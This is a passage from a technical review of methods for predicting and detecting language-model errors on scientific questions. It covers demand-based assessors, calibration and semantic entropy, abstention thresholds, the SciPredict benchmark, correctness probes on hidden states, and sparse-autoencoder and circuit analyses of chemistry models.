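| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average word vector | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On familiar benchmarks, the demand scores did no better than the fine-tuned model. Their advantage appeared when the test questions came from tasks or whole benchmarks left out of training. Even then, an AUROC of 0.747 means that the assessor puts about one in four pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar benchmarks.)

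On new benchmarks, the probabilities stayed more accurate than the ranking. The predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. A laboratory could use such an assessor to estimate how many of 500 new questions a model will get right, but it would have more trouble predicting which ones.

The scores for familiar benchmarks probably overstate how well every method predicts success. Those tests mixed questions from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so an assessor can do well by recognising which benchmark a question resembles. The average word vector captures little beyond a question's topic, yet it still reached 0.805. A chemist choosing among fifty questions about the same kind of reaction would probably get weaker predictions.

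Predictions were also less accurate for reasoning models, the ones most like today's. On new benchmarks, the preprint's AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's success fell only from 0.882 to 0.826, but for o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. For two of the distilled DeepSeek reasoning models, the single difficulty rating predicted success slightly better than all 19 scores (0.703 against 0.691, and 0.710 against 0.703). Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the training questions and expect wider coverage to recover most of the loss. If they are right, a laboratory should score a few hundred of its own questions and add them to the predictor's training data.

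### Whether the scales explain failures

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. Their most persuasive examples are benchmarks whose results had seemed to conflict. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Many of the easy problems have a reasoning demand around level 3, while more of the hard ones are at level 4. The model's success rate falls fastest around these levels, so a modest rise in demand lowers the score sharply.

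The scales also show that GPQA's highest demands are for knowledge, although companies often cite it as a test of reasoning. Its reasoning demands cluster around level 3. The harder "Diamond" subset requires more knowledge but, if anything, slightly less reasoning. This agrees with the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which added facts raised GPQA scores.

Both accounts came after the results were known, however, and neither involved changing a question. A researcher could test a profile by adding the relevant facts to questions on which a model falls short only in knowledge and to questions on which it falls short only in reasoning. If the profile is right, success should rise a good deal on the knowledge questions and hardly at all on the others. Without such an experiment, "not enough knowledge" is a plausible label for a failure, much like "function error", with the advantage that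 the assessor can assign it before the model answers.

Much smaller sets of scores predict nearly as well as the full set, so accurate predictions don't show that the 18 scales measure 18 real abilities. With only six of the 19 scores, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.742, against 0.747 for all 19. The three scores that concern neither ability nor knowledge (atypicality, volume and unguessability) alone reached 0.742 on familiar benchmarks. The most useful score overall was the one for recognising the limits of one's knowledge. It may well measure that, but GPT-4o may also give it high values whenever a question looks hard.

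The way demands combine is another weak point. The example with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) assumes that spare ability on one scale can't make up for a shortfall on another. With a = 1, the formula from item response theory gives separate chances of success of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% on the four scales. If the weakest scale decides the outcome, the model has a 12% chance of success. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues tried simple formulas that average the separate chances. Here a geometric mean gives 52% and an ordinary mean gives 67%, so neither confidently predicts failure. None of these formulas matched the random forest, which can learn from the data how demands interact. But the forest's many branching rules make its predictions harder to explain than predictions based on four numbers.

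The levels are based on judgement. Zhou and colleagues chose them with education statistics in mind, but did not test large samples of people to see whether one in 10,000 could answer questions at level 5. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes calibrating questions against the world population, which would give the levels a firmer meaning. The two papers share several authors.

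### Newer models and longer tasks

The published profiles are of models that are now old, and the project's website shows only the original 15. The strongest of these, o1, got 84.3% of the questions right. Microsoft says GPT-5 improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no profile for it. Independent replications would be especially valuable because the people who wrote the rubrics also checked the ratings and ran the tests.

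We can't simply add a 2026 model to the same chart. When fitting each curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20, and this point carries half the total weight. It has a modest effect on a model whose success rate falls below 50% between levels 1 and 5. But if a model still passes most level 5 questions, its curve crosses 50% at a level where there are no questions, and the artificial point largely determines where. An ability of 7 is therefore an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second set of rubrics that would divide the current 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+, along with harder questions to fill them.

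The question set covers long tasks poorly. Its selection rules excluded tasks that need lengthy answers or have several valid ones, such as designing an experiment or writing a literature review. It is also text only and contains few tasks in which a model has to act, see the result and adapt.

An analysis that needs a single level 4 inference and one that needs twelve both score 4 for logical reasoning. Only the volume score reflects the eleven extra inferences, any of which could be wrong. Tools also change the demands on the model. An agent that can search the literature needs less knowledge of its own, and one that can run code has to do less arithmetic itself, so a profile of the model alone may not predict well what the agent can do. A laboratory would have to profile the agent together with its scaffold.

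Some failures have little to do with ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's propensities, its tendencies to behave in certain ways, are also central to its performance. For example, a model might tend to pick whichever catalyst the question names first. "A or B" and "B or A" make the same demands, so an assessor working from demands should give both versions the same chance of success, even if the model gets only one right.

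The assessor also predicts success without seeing any answer. If a model answers the same question ten times and is right seven times, all ten answers get the same score. To pick out the three wrong ones, a researcher needs information from the answers or from the model as it produced them.

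## Detecting a wrong answer from confidence and internal activations

The simplest way to look for wrong answers is to ask the model how sure it is of each answer. Researchers also use three other signals, which need more computation or more access to the model.

| Signal | How a researcher gets it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | Only the model's text |
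| Token probability | Read the probability that the model gave each token of its answer | Token probabilities, which some companies don't release |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Several times the computing |
| Correctness probe | Train a classifier on hidden states from answers already marked right or wrong | The model's files and a set of marked answers |

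Measuring confidence in a whole answer requires combining its token probabilities into one number. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) used the geometric mean. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is the cube root of that, 0.71. A low value may mean that the model spread its probability over different answers, or only over different wordings of the same answer.

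Differences in wording also make repeated answers hard to compare, because "A" and "the first catalyst" are different strings with the same meaning. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a widely used solution, semantic entropy, in *Nature*. A program groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. In the simplest version, semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups, where p is the share of answers in each group.

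Suppose a chemist asks a model ten times which of two catalysts gives the higher yield. Seven answers are A, two are B and one is that there is no difference. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten answers were A, it would be 0, however they were worded. Without grouping answers by meaning, ten different wordings of "A" would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. The method needs about five to ten answers per question, and it misses any error that the model makes every time.

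### Measuring whether confidence is accurate

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points. The expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over all levels of confidence, weighted by the number of answers at each level. If the same model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the gap is 5 points and the calibration error is 17.5 points. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, uses a variant that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. The variant gives large gaps more weight, and here it equals 21.5 points.

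A researcher with enough graded answers can correct this kind of error. Here, reading "90%" as 60% and "60%" as 55% reduces the calibration error on these answers to zero. But the AUROC stays at 0.53 because the correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, and the model still gives nearly the same confidence to its right and wrong answers.

Temperature scaling corrects token probabilities in a similar way. It divides the raw scores used to compute the probabilities by a constant. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o needed a constant of 4.1 on multiple-choice trivia, so its raw probabilities were far too extreme. After scaling, the calibration error was 4.6 points. The AUROC was 0.90, so unlike the invented model's confidence,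 GPT-4o's probabilities were useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and only their scale was off.

### Answering fewer questions

A researcher who has a confidence score for each answer can discard the answers that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong answers but also right ones. The share of questions that still get an answer is called coverage. Zong and colleagues measured this trade-off for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. The table converts their percentages into answers per 1,000 questions.

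| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question with no further instructions | about 450 | about 520 | about 30 |
| Keep the answers with the highest stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 436 |
| Tell the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 |

Letting the model answer "I don't know" removed most of the errors but also half of the right answers. Keeping only the most confident answers instead gave 156 more right answers and 118 more wrong ones. Neither method is better in general, because the extra answers suit a chemist who can check each one in a minute but not one who will spend a week in the laboratory acting on each.

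The confidence threshold for giving an answer should depend on the relative values of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and no answer is worth 0.4 because it sends the chemist to a better source. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%. If a wrong answer loses 5 points, the threshold rises to 90%. This calculation is less reliable when the model is poorly calibrated, because the chemist can't tell which stated confidence corresponds to a 70% chance of being right. Conformal methods can also set a threshold, with a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

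*I-CALM* uses a prompt that assigns scores of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, then lets the model decide whether to answer. The prompt also asks for a confidence rating and includes a few principles about honesty. On average over three models, this separated right from wrong answers better than a threshold on stated confidence. For GPT-5 mini it did slightly worse, with 35.5% of the given answers wrong, compared with 32.3% for the threshold at the same coverage.

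### Predicting the results of experiments

Obscure facts are a fairly easy test of a model's confidence, because the model has either learned the fact or not. Predicting the result of a new experiment is a harder test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 405 such predictions, drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after 31 March 2025, too late for the models to have seen them in training. Specialists spent 7,380 hours extracting the experiments' set-ups and measurements, writing a question about each outcome, and reviewing one another's work. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search so the models couldn't look up the papers.

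The 15 models were right between 14% and 26% of the time. Human experts, each answering questions in their own subfield, were right about 20% of the time. The experts were right least often in chemistry, at 8.8%, compared with 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics.

Even these figures overstate the ability of the weakest models. Two-fifths of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those and getting the rest wrong would give a score between 10% and 13%.

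For each question, models and experts also rated their confidence, the question's difficulty, and how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

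An expert in this study would therefore be much more useful to a laboratory than a model with the same average score, because the laboratory could act on the expert's most reliable predictions and test the rest. But if experts were right at least 5% of the time at every rating and 20% of the time overall, at most a fifth of their answers can have been in the group that was 80% accurate.

Models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as predictable, although the models' own ratings did not identify those questions. A laboratory could ask a specialist to rate each proposed experiment and consult the model only about the predictable ones, but the specialist can usually predict those results alone.

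**Answer format.** Models did best on multiple-choice questions, worse on questions that needed a written prediction, and worst on those that needed a number. To check whether the multiple-choice questions covered easier experiments, Sehwag and colleagues asked them again without the options, and accuracy fell for nearly every model family. The scores without options are a better guide to how well a model will answer a researcher's open question.

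**Background knowledge.** Specialists also listed the earlier findings relevant to each experiment. Adding these to the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, and by 1.2 to 5.8 points depending on the model. The models' stated confidence hardly changed.

Separate questions showed that each model already knew more than 70% of the listed points. Yet most models became less accurate when the points they knew were removed. This fits the earlier experiment in which small models improved when given facts they knew but had not recalled. When models had to write their own background notes, most did worse than with no notes. Adding those notes to the specialists' list rarely helped either.

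*SciPredict* tested only models' stated confidence. Token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers might have detected wrong answers better on the same questions. The newest models in the study (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) are also about a year old, and there seem to be no public calibration figures on science questions for models from late 2026.

Anyone who measures these signals in future will have to separate doubt from safety refusals. Claude Fable 5 declines some questions in biology and other sensitive areas because of Anthropic's safeguards, and a biologist can't infer from such a refusal whether the model knew the answer. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

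### Whether models act on their confidence

The ratings in *SciPredict* may be connected to the model's other behavior. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of such a connection, at least for trivia. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain and recorded the scaled probability of each chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with an extra option for not answering, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time.

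GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or skip a question when its confidence was around 77%.

Some other factor might still affect both confidence and abstention. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. They averaged the model's hidden states over 25 questions on which it was confident, then subtracted the average over 25 on which it was not. Adding this difference to the hidden states on new questions cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

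Boosting Gemma's confidence made it answer nearly every question but added no knowledge. The boosted version was right on 53.7% of the questions it answered, compared with 59.2% for the version with lowered confidence. So confidence can control whether a model answers without being a good guide to whether the answer is right. In all four models in the study, whether the model answered also depended partly on the confidence it states when asked, although this stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did.

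GPT-4o didn't make good use of its token probabilities either. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest token probabilities, at least 81% of its answers would have been right, assuming the AUROC of 0.90 holds for these questions. Some of the shortfall may come from the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o may have abstained for that reason as well as because of low confidence.

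Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given level, but it didn't follow this instruction reliably. When its measured confidence was 80% and the required level was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. A researcher who has token probabilities should probably apply the threshold to the finished answers instead of describing it in the prompt.

### Uncertainty in reasoning traces

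A model that writes a reasoning trace produces hundreds or thousands of token probabilities before its answer. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for two patterns in these probabilities. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and continues without much hesitation. For example, it might misidentify a reaction's rate-limiting step in its second sentence and derive the rest correctly from that mistake. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an answer. It might favour catalyst A, reconsider, favour B, and end with whichever it reached last.

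Which tokens best predict failure depends on which of the two patterns holds. If the model commits early, its uncertainty in the first few hundred tokens should best predict whether it will fail, and including the later, more fluent tokens should only weaken the prediction. If it stays uncertain, every further token should improve the prediction.

Thoria and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty at each token in five ways, such as the gap between its two most probable tokens. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. For each length, they trained a simple classifier to predict failure from these ten numbers and compared it with one that used the whole trace.

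The paper examines 23 settings, most of them a single model on a single benchmark. In 14, an early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did, which the paper classifies as committed failure. It classifies the other nine as persistent uncertainty. On GPQA, GPT-4o and Gemma4-31B fell under committed failure, while Qwen3.5-122B fell under persistent uncertainty.

This evidence for two separate kinds of failure is weaker than it looks. Thoria and colleagues report that the early part did better in all 14 committed settings, but they classified settings as committed largely because the early part did better. They also chose the best of several starting lengths, which favours the early part even if it has no real advantage. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1. The labels describe a model's failures on a whole benchmark, so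 a chemist can't use them to tell which kind of failure a particular trace contains.

On GPQA, agreement among 15 answers detected failures much better than token uncertainty from a single trace in all three models tested, scoring about 0.78 compared with about 0.42. This included a model from the committed group, even though committed failure should be a serious problem for agreement, since a model that always commits to the same wrong path will give the same wrong answer each time. Combining the two methods added between 0.026 and 0.045, which could be chance with so few questions. Token uncertainty needs only one answer, however. For Gemma, Thoria and colleagues could skip the repeated answers on the 30% of questions where the model was most certain and still catch nearly all the failures.

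### Building a correctness probe

All the signals so far come from the model's output. A probe instead checks the model's hidden states for signs of an error, and one of the simplest probes needs only averages and a multiplication. The researcher collects questions, each with a known right answer and some wrong answers, and feeds the model each question followed by one of its answers, repeating this for every answer. The hidden state at the last token can carry information about how well the answer fits the question. The rest of the method has three steps.

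1. For each question, subtract the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right answer.
2. Average these differences over all the questions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the correctness direction, d.
3. Score a new answer with hidden state h by the dot product d · h, which measures how far h points along the direction.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. On one question, the right answer has hidden state (0.8, 0.6) and the wrong answer has (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (0.2, −0.2). On another, the right answer has (1, 0) and the wrong one has (0.8, 0.6), a difference of (0.2, −0.6). The average difference is (0.2, −0.4), which becomes (0.45, −0.89) when scaled to length 1. A new answer with hidden state (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.18, and one with (0.28, 0.96) scores −0.73, so the probe ranks the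 first answer higher.

The first step needs wrong answers for comparison. If the researcher instead subtracted the hidden state for a question given without an answer, the direction would mostly capture whether an answer is present, regardless of whether it is right.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) calculated the direction this way from 50 questions. Such a score is worth calculating only if it improves on the model's own token probabilities, which don't require marked answers.

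In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better than earlier methods by training probes on the hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer, such as the "92" in a sentence about yield. The probes worked on new tasks only when those tasks needed a similar skill, so a laboratory that trained a probe on factual recall should not expect it to catch errors in calculation. Servedio and colleagues (2025) objected that many earlier successes relied on artificial true and false statements, which are unlike the errors models make in their own text.

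A probe may miss some errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether its answer is true. They found that one type of false answer had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of true answers, so standard detectors failed on it, while another type formed distinct clusters and was easy to detect. If they are right, a probe could mistake a yield recalled from the wrong reaction for a correct one, but would easily detect a yield the model made up.

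### What a probe adds to cheaper signals

A probe with a high AUROC may add no information beyond what is already in the answer's text and probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using two small models and questions about cybersecurity. They first combined everything available without hidden states, including the prompt, the answer's text, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. Then they added a probe's score and measured the change. In the open-ended task, the models had to name catalogued attack techniques and software weaknesses by their identifiers, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist.

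| Task and model | Cheaper signals (AUROC) | Probe alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

In the open-ended task, a probe with an AUROC of 0.944 added only 0.002 to signals that are easier to obtain. There was little room for improvement, since the identifier's text alone reached 0.983 for Qwen. The probes added more on multiple-choice questions, but Llama's gain of 0.060 shrank to 0.039 once the easier signals included the explanation that Llama wrote with its answer, so part of what the probe had detected was also present in that explanation.

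*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. They were more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer. The paper's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must contain that information. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

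### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can also score well by recognising hard questions. For example, if a model answers 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones correctly, a detector that gives every easy question one score and every hard question a lower one has an AUROC of 0.81. But it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and neither can an assessor that works from a question's demands.

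There is some evidence that ordinary probes rely largely on information that different models share. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. Both kinds of probe did about equally well on standard tests. The other model's hidden states can't contain signals of uncertainty specific to the first model, so the probes must have used something common to both, such as the question's difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that any advantage from using a model's own hidden states is hidden because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

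A better test compares a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this test on a small model that passes each token through its layers four times. The model worked on logic puzzles, and a probe read only the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Kirin excluded traces that had already stated an answer by that point.

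Across different questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But the token probabilities contained no information about how hard each puzzle was. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin added features such as proof length and the number of rules. Combined with the token probabilities, these features reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Adding the probe to them gave 0.734, a gain small enough to be chance.

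When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Since the puzzle was the same, the probe was detecting something about the particular attempt, not the puzzle's difficulty. But a simple program that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%.

Both seem to have detected haste. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its trace than the right answer did in its own. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the wrong attempt finished first, but in only 52% of the others, close to chance. This resembles the committed failure that Thoria and colleagues describe, although Kirin checked the timing only after seeing the main result. On grade-school mathematics, the probe preferred the right answer in only 53% of pairs, so the finding may not extend beyond these puzzles.

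When the model had already produced several answers to the same puzzle, combining the early probe with their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain. A chemist who can generate ten answers to a question should therefore start by comparing them. A probe makes more sense for a laboratory that runs thousands of questions and can generate only one answer to each, if it has graded answers from the same kind of task. Even then, the probe's score won't show whether the model recalled a yield incorrectly or misjudged a mechanism. Researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders and related methods to find out.

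## Identifying the concepts and computations inside scientific models

A chemist who knew why a model got a reaction yield wrong could predict which other questions it would get wrong. Researchers look for such reasons by breaking a model's hidden states into recognisable concepts, and by changing parts of its computation to see how the output changes. In science, they have mostly studied specialised models trained on molecules, proteins or cells. These models are far smaller than today's best general models, and researchers can check their interpretations against the many relevant concepts that chemists and biologists have already catalogued.

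### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state, often called a neuron, rarely stands for a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give its standard form. It encodes a hidden state x as a list of feature strengths f, then decodes f into an approximation x̂:

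f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list f is much longer than x, but the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises the number of active features or their total strength, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In a common variant called TopK, σ keeps only the k largest strengths, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

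Suppose a hidden state holds the values of two neurons, and the dictionary has three directions: carbonyl (1, 0), amine (0, 1) and nitrate (0.6, 0.8). A molecule has the hidden state (1.2, 1.6). The encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With k = 1, it keeps only the largest, nitrate, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the hidden state. Carbonyl and amine could also rebuild it, but that would take two features with a total strength of 2.8. Neither neuron could identify nitrate by itself, because the first is also active for carbonyl and the second for amine.

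### Matching features to known concepts

The features have no labels after training, so researchers compare them with labelled examples to work out what they represent. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) did this for SMI-TED, a model that converts a molecule's written formula into a vector of 768 numbers and can convert the vector back into a molecule. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the vectors of 5 million molecules, with 6,144 features, of which 80 are active at a time. For each of 14 functional groups (small groups of atoms with characteristic chemistry), they found the feature and the neuron that detected it best.

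They scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of molecules activating a feature that contain the group) and recall (the share of molecules containing the group that activate the feature). A perfect detector scores 1. The gap between features and neurons was widest for rare groups.

| Group | Share of training molecules | Best feature (F1) | Best neuron (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
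| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 |
| Cyanamide | 0.1% | 0.667 | 0.030 |
| Acetylenic carbon | 0.8% | 0.933 | 0.079 |

The comparison somewhat favours the features, since there are eight times as many features as neurons to choose from. A single neuron is also a weaker baseline than a probe, which can combine all 768 numbers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs testing against stronger alternatives.

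The features also predicted whether molecules are toxic about as reliably as neurons did (area under the precision–recall curve of 0.606 against 0.603). These predictions relied on 19 features instead of 213 neurons, and a chemist could inspect 19 features in an afternoon.

Even if one feature detects nitrate well, other concepts may not have a single feature of their own. A carbonyl feature may split into separate features for ketones, esters and amides. Or a general carbonyl feature may stay inactive for amides because a narrower amide feature activates instead, so an inactive carbonyl feature doesn't prove that the model missed the carbonyl. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that features in models of DNA often capture fragments or mixtures of biological concepts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*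 (Liu and Deng, 2026) adds that the usual labelling methods assume every feature has a meaning, but some may only play a role in the computation.

An autoencoder can lack features for facts that the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough even though an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features if their random starting values differ. A researcher who finds a "carbonyl feature" should therefore train a second autoencoder and check whether the feature appears again.

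O'Neill and colleagues attribute many of these problems to training autoencoders on all kinds of text, which makes an autoencoder use most of its limited dictionary for the most common patterns. They trained autoencoders on the hidden states of two Gemma 2 models processing about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance than general ones of the same size, and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. This is a sensible approach for a laboratory that studies one subject. But better reconstruction doesn't show that two training runs would produce the same features, and if a wrong diagnosis came from a general tendency such as agreeing with the user, a dictionary trained on medical questions might have no feature for that tendency.

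Another remedy is to change how the sparse autoencoder is trained. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a method that disrupts patterns of words occurring together. The method reduced absorption and improved results on unfamiliar text.

### Reasoning or its vocabulary

A researcher can check a nitrate feature against a list of molecules, but no such list exists for reasoning. Several studies have identified "reasoning features" by finding features that are more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary text. But reasoning traces also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", and a feature might respond only to those words.

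Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from web text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into the web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features responded, some only weakly. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% responded strongly.

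They then examined 248 of the features that hadn't responded. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected and tried to write text that activated it without containing any reasoning. It also rephrased real reasoning so that the feature switched off. None of the 248 features passed these tests. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

The sparsity penalty may cause this. Suppose a hidden state contains the cue "wait" with strength 1 along one direction, and reasoning content, also of length 1, spread evenly over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 on each. If the directions are all at right angles and the penalty is λ times the total strength, the best code subtracts λ/2 from every strength and sets any negative result to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and all 100 parts of the reasoning content disappear.

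Ma and colleagues deliberately made their test strict, with up to ten rounds of searching for counterexamples. They tested only single features, so reasoning might still be visible in many features taken together. But a chemist who sees a feature labelled "weighing the evidence" activate in a trace learns little more than that the trace contains phrases people usually use when weighing evidence.

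### Removing parts of a computation

Even a perfectly labelled feature may have no effect on a model's output, and the same is true of information found by a probe. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) found features in Boltz-2, a model of protein structure, that predicted the model's estimates of how tightly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein (R² = 0.528). The study didn't remove the features to see whether the estimates changed, so we don't know whether Boltz-2 uses them.

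Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of removing the carbonyl feature by setting it to zero and converting the vector back into a molecule. The resulting molecule kept the original core but lost the carbonyl group and gained a chain of five carbon atoms. This shows that the feature carries information the model needs to rebuild the group. However, they give examples for only three features, report no success rate, and don't test whether property predictions also depend on the features.

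In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) looked for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one step of a computation. Their model writes molecules in SMILES, a notation in which a repeated digit joins two atoms into a ring and parentheses enclose a branch. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, is written C1CCCCC1. To write SMILES correctly, the model has to keep track of which rings and branches are still open.

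The model has six layers with eight attention heads each. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and its attention weights give the share it takes from each position. Varadi and colleagues measured how much attention each head paid to the matching opening symbol when the model closed a ring or branch. Then they removed heads one at a time and counted how many of 10,000 generated molecules were valid. Nearly all were valid with every head in place. Layer numbers in the table start at 0.

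| Head removed | Attention to the opening symbol | Valid molecules after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 7 (rings) | 30.7% | 79.6% |
| Layer 1, head 2 (rings) | 3.3% | 25.4% |
| Layer 2, head 3 (branches) | 49.0% | 63.7% |
| Random heads, average of ten | – | 90.3% |

The model depends far more on head 2 in layer 1 to close rings than on head 7 in layer 2, which a researcher would have picked from attention alone. Head 2 hardly attends to the opening digit. Removing it lowered the score of the correct ring digit much more than the scores of unrelated symbols, which suggests that the removal didn't just damage the model in general. The same caution about attention applies to protein models. Their attention often links parts of a protein that are close together in space, but *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, points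 out that this doesn't prove that their predictions rely on structure.

A model can also use information only weakly even when that information is easy to read from its hidden state. A probe on the model's fourth layer (layer 3, counting from zero) predicted with 99.08% accuracy how many more bonds an atom could form. When Varadi and colleagues shifted the hidden state along the probe's direction, double and triple bonds became more likely, as expected, but the model rarely changed its choice of bond.

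They also trained sparse autoencoders on the model and tested them on different SMILES spellings of the same molecule. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. In the first layer, both spellings activated nearly the same features (an overlap of 0.97, where 1 is identical). The overlap was lower in deeper layers and with larger dictionaries, so some of those features depend on the spelling as well as the chemistry.

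### Copying a value from one run to another

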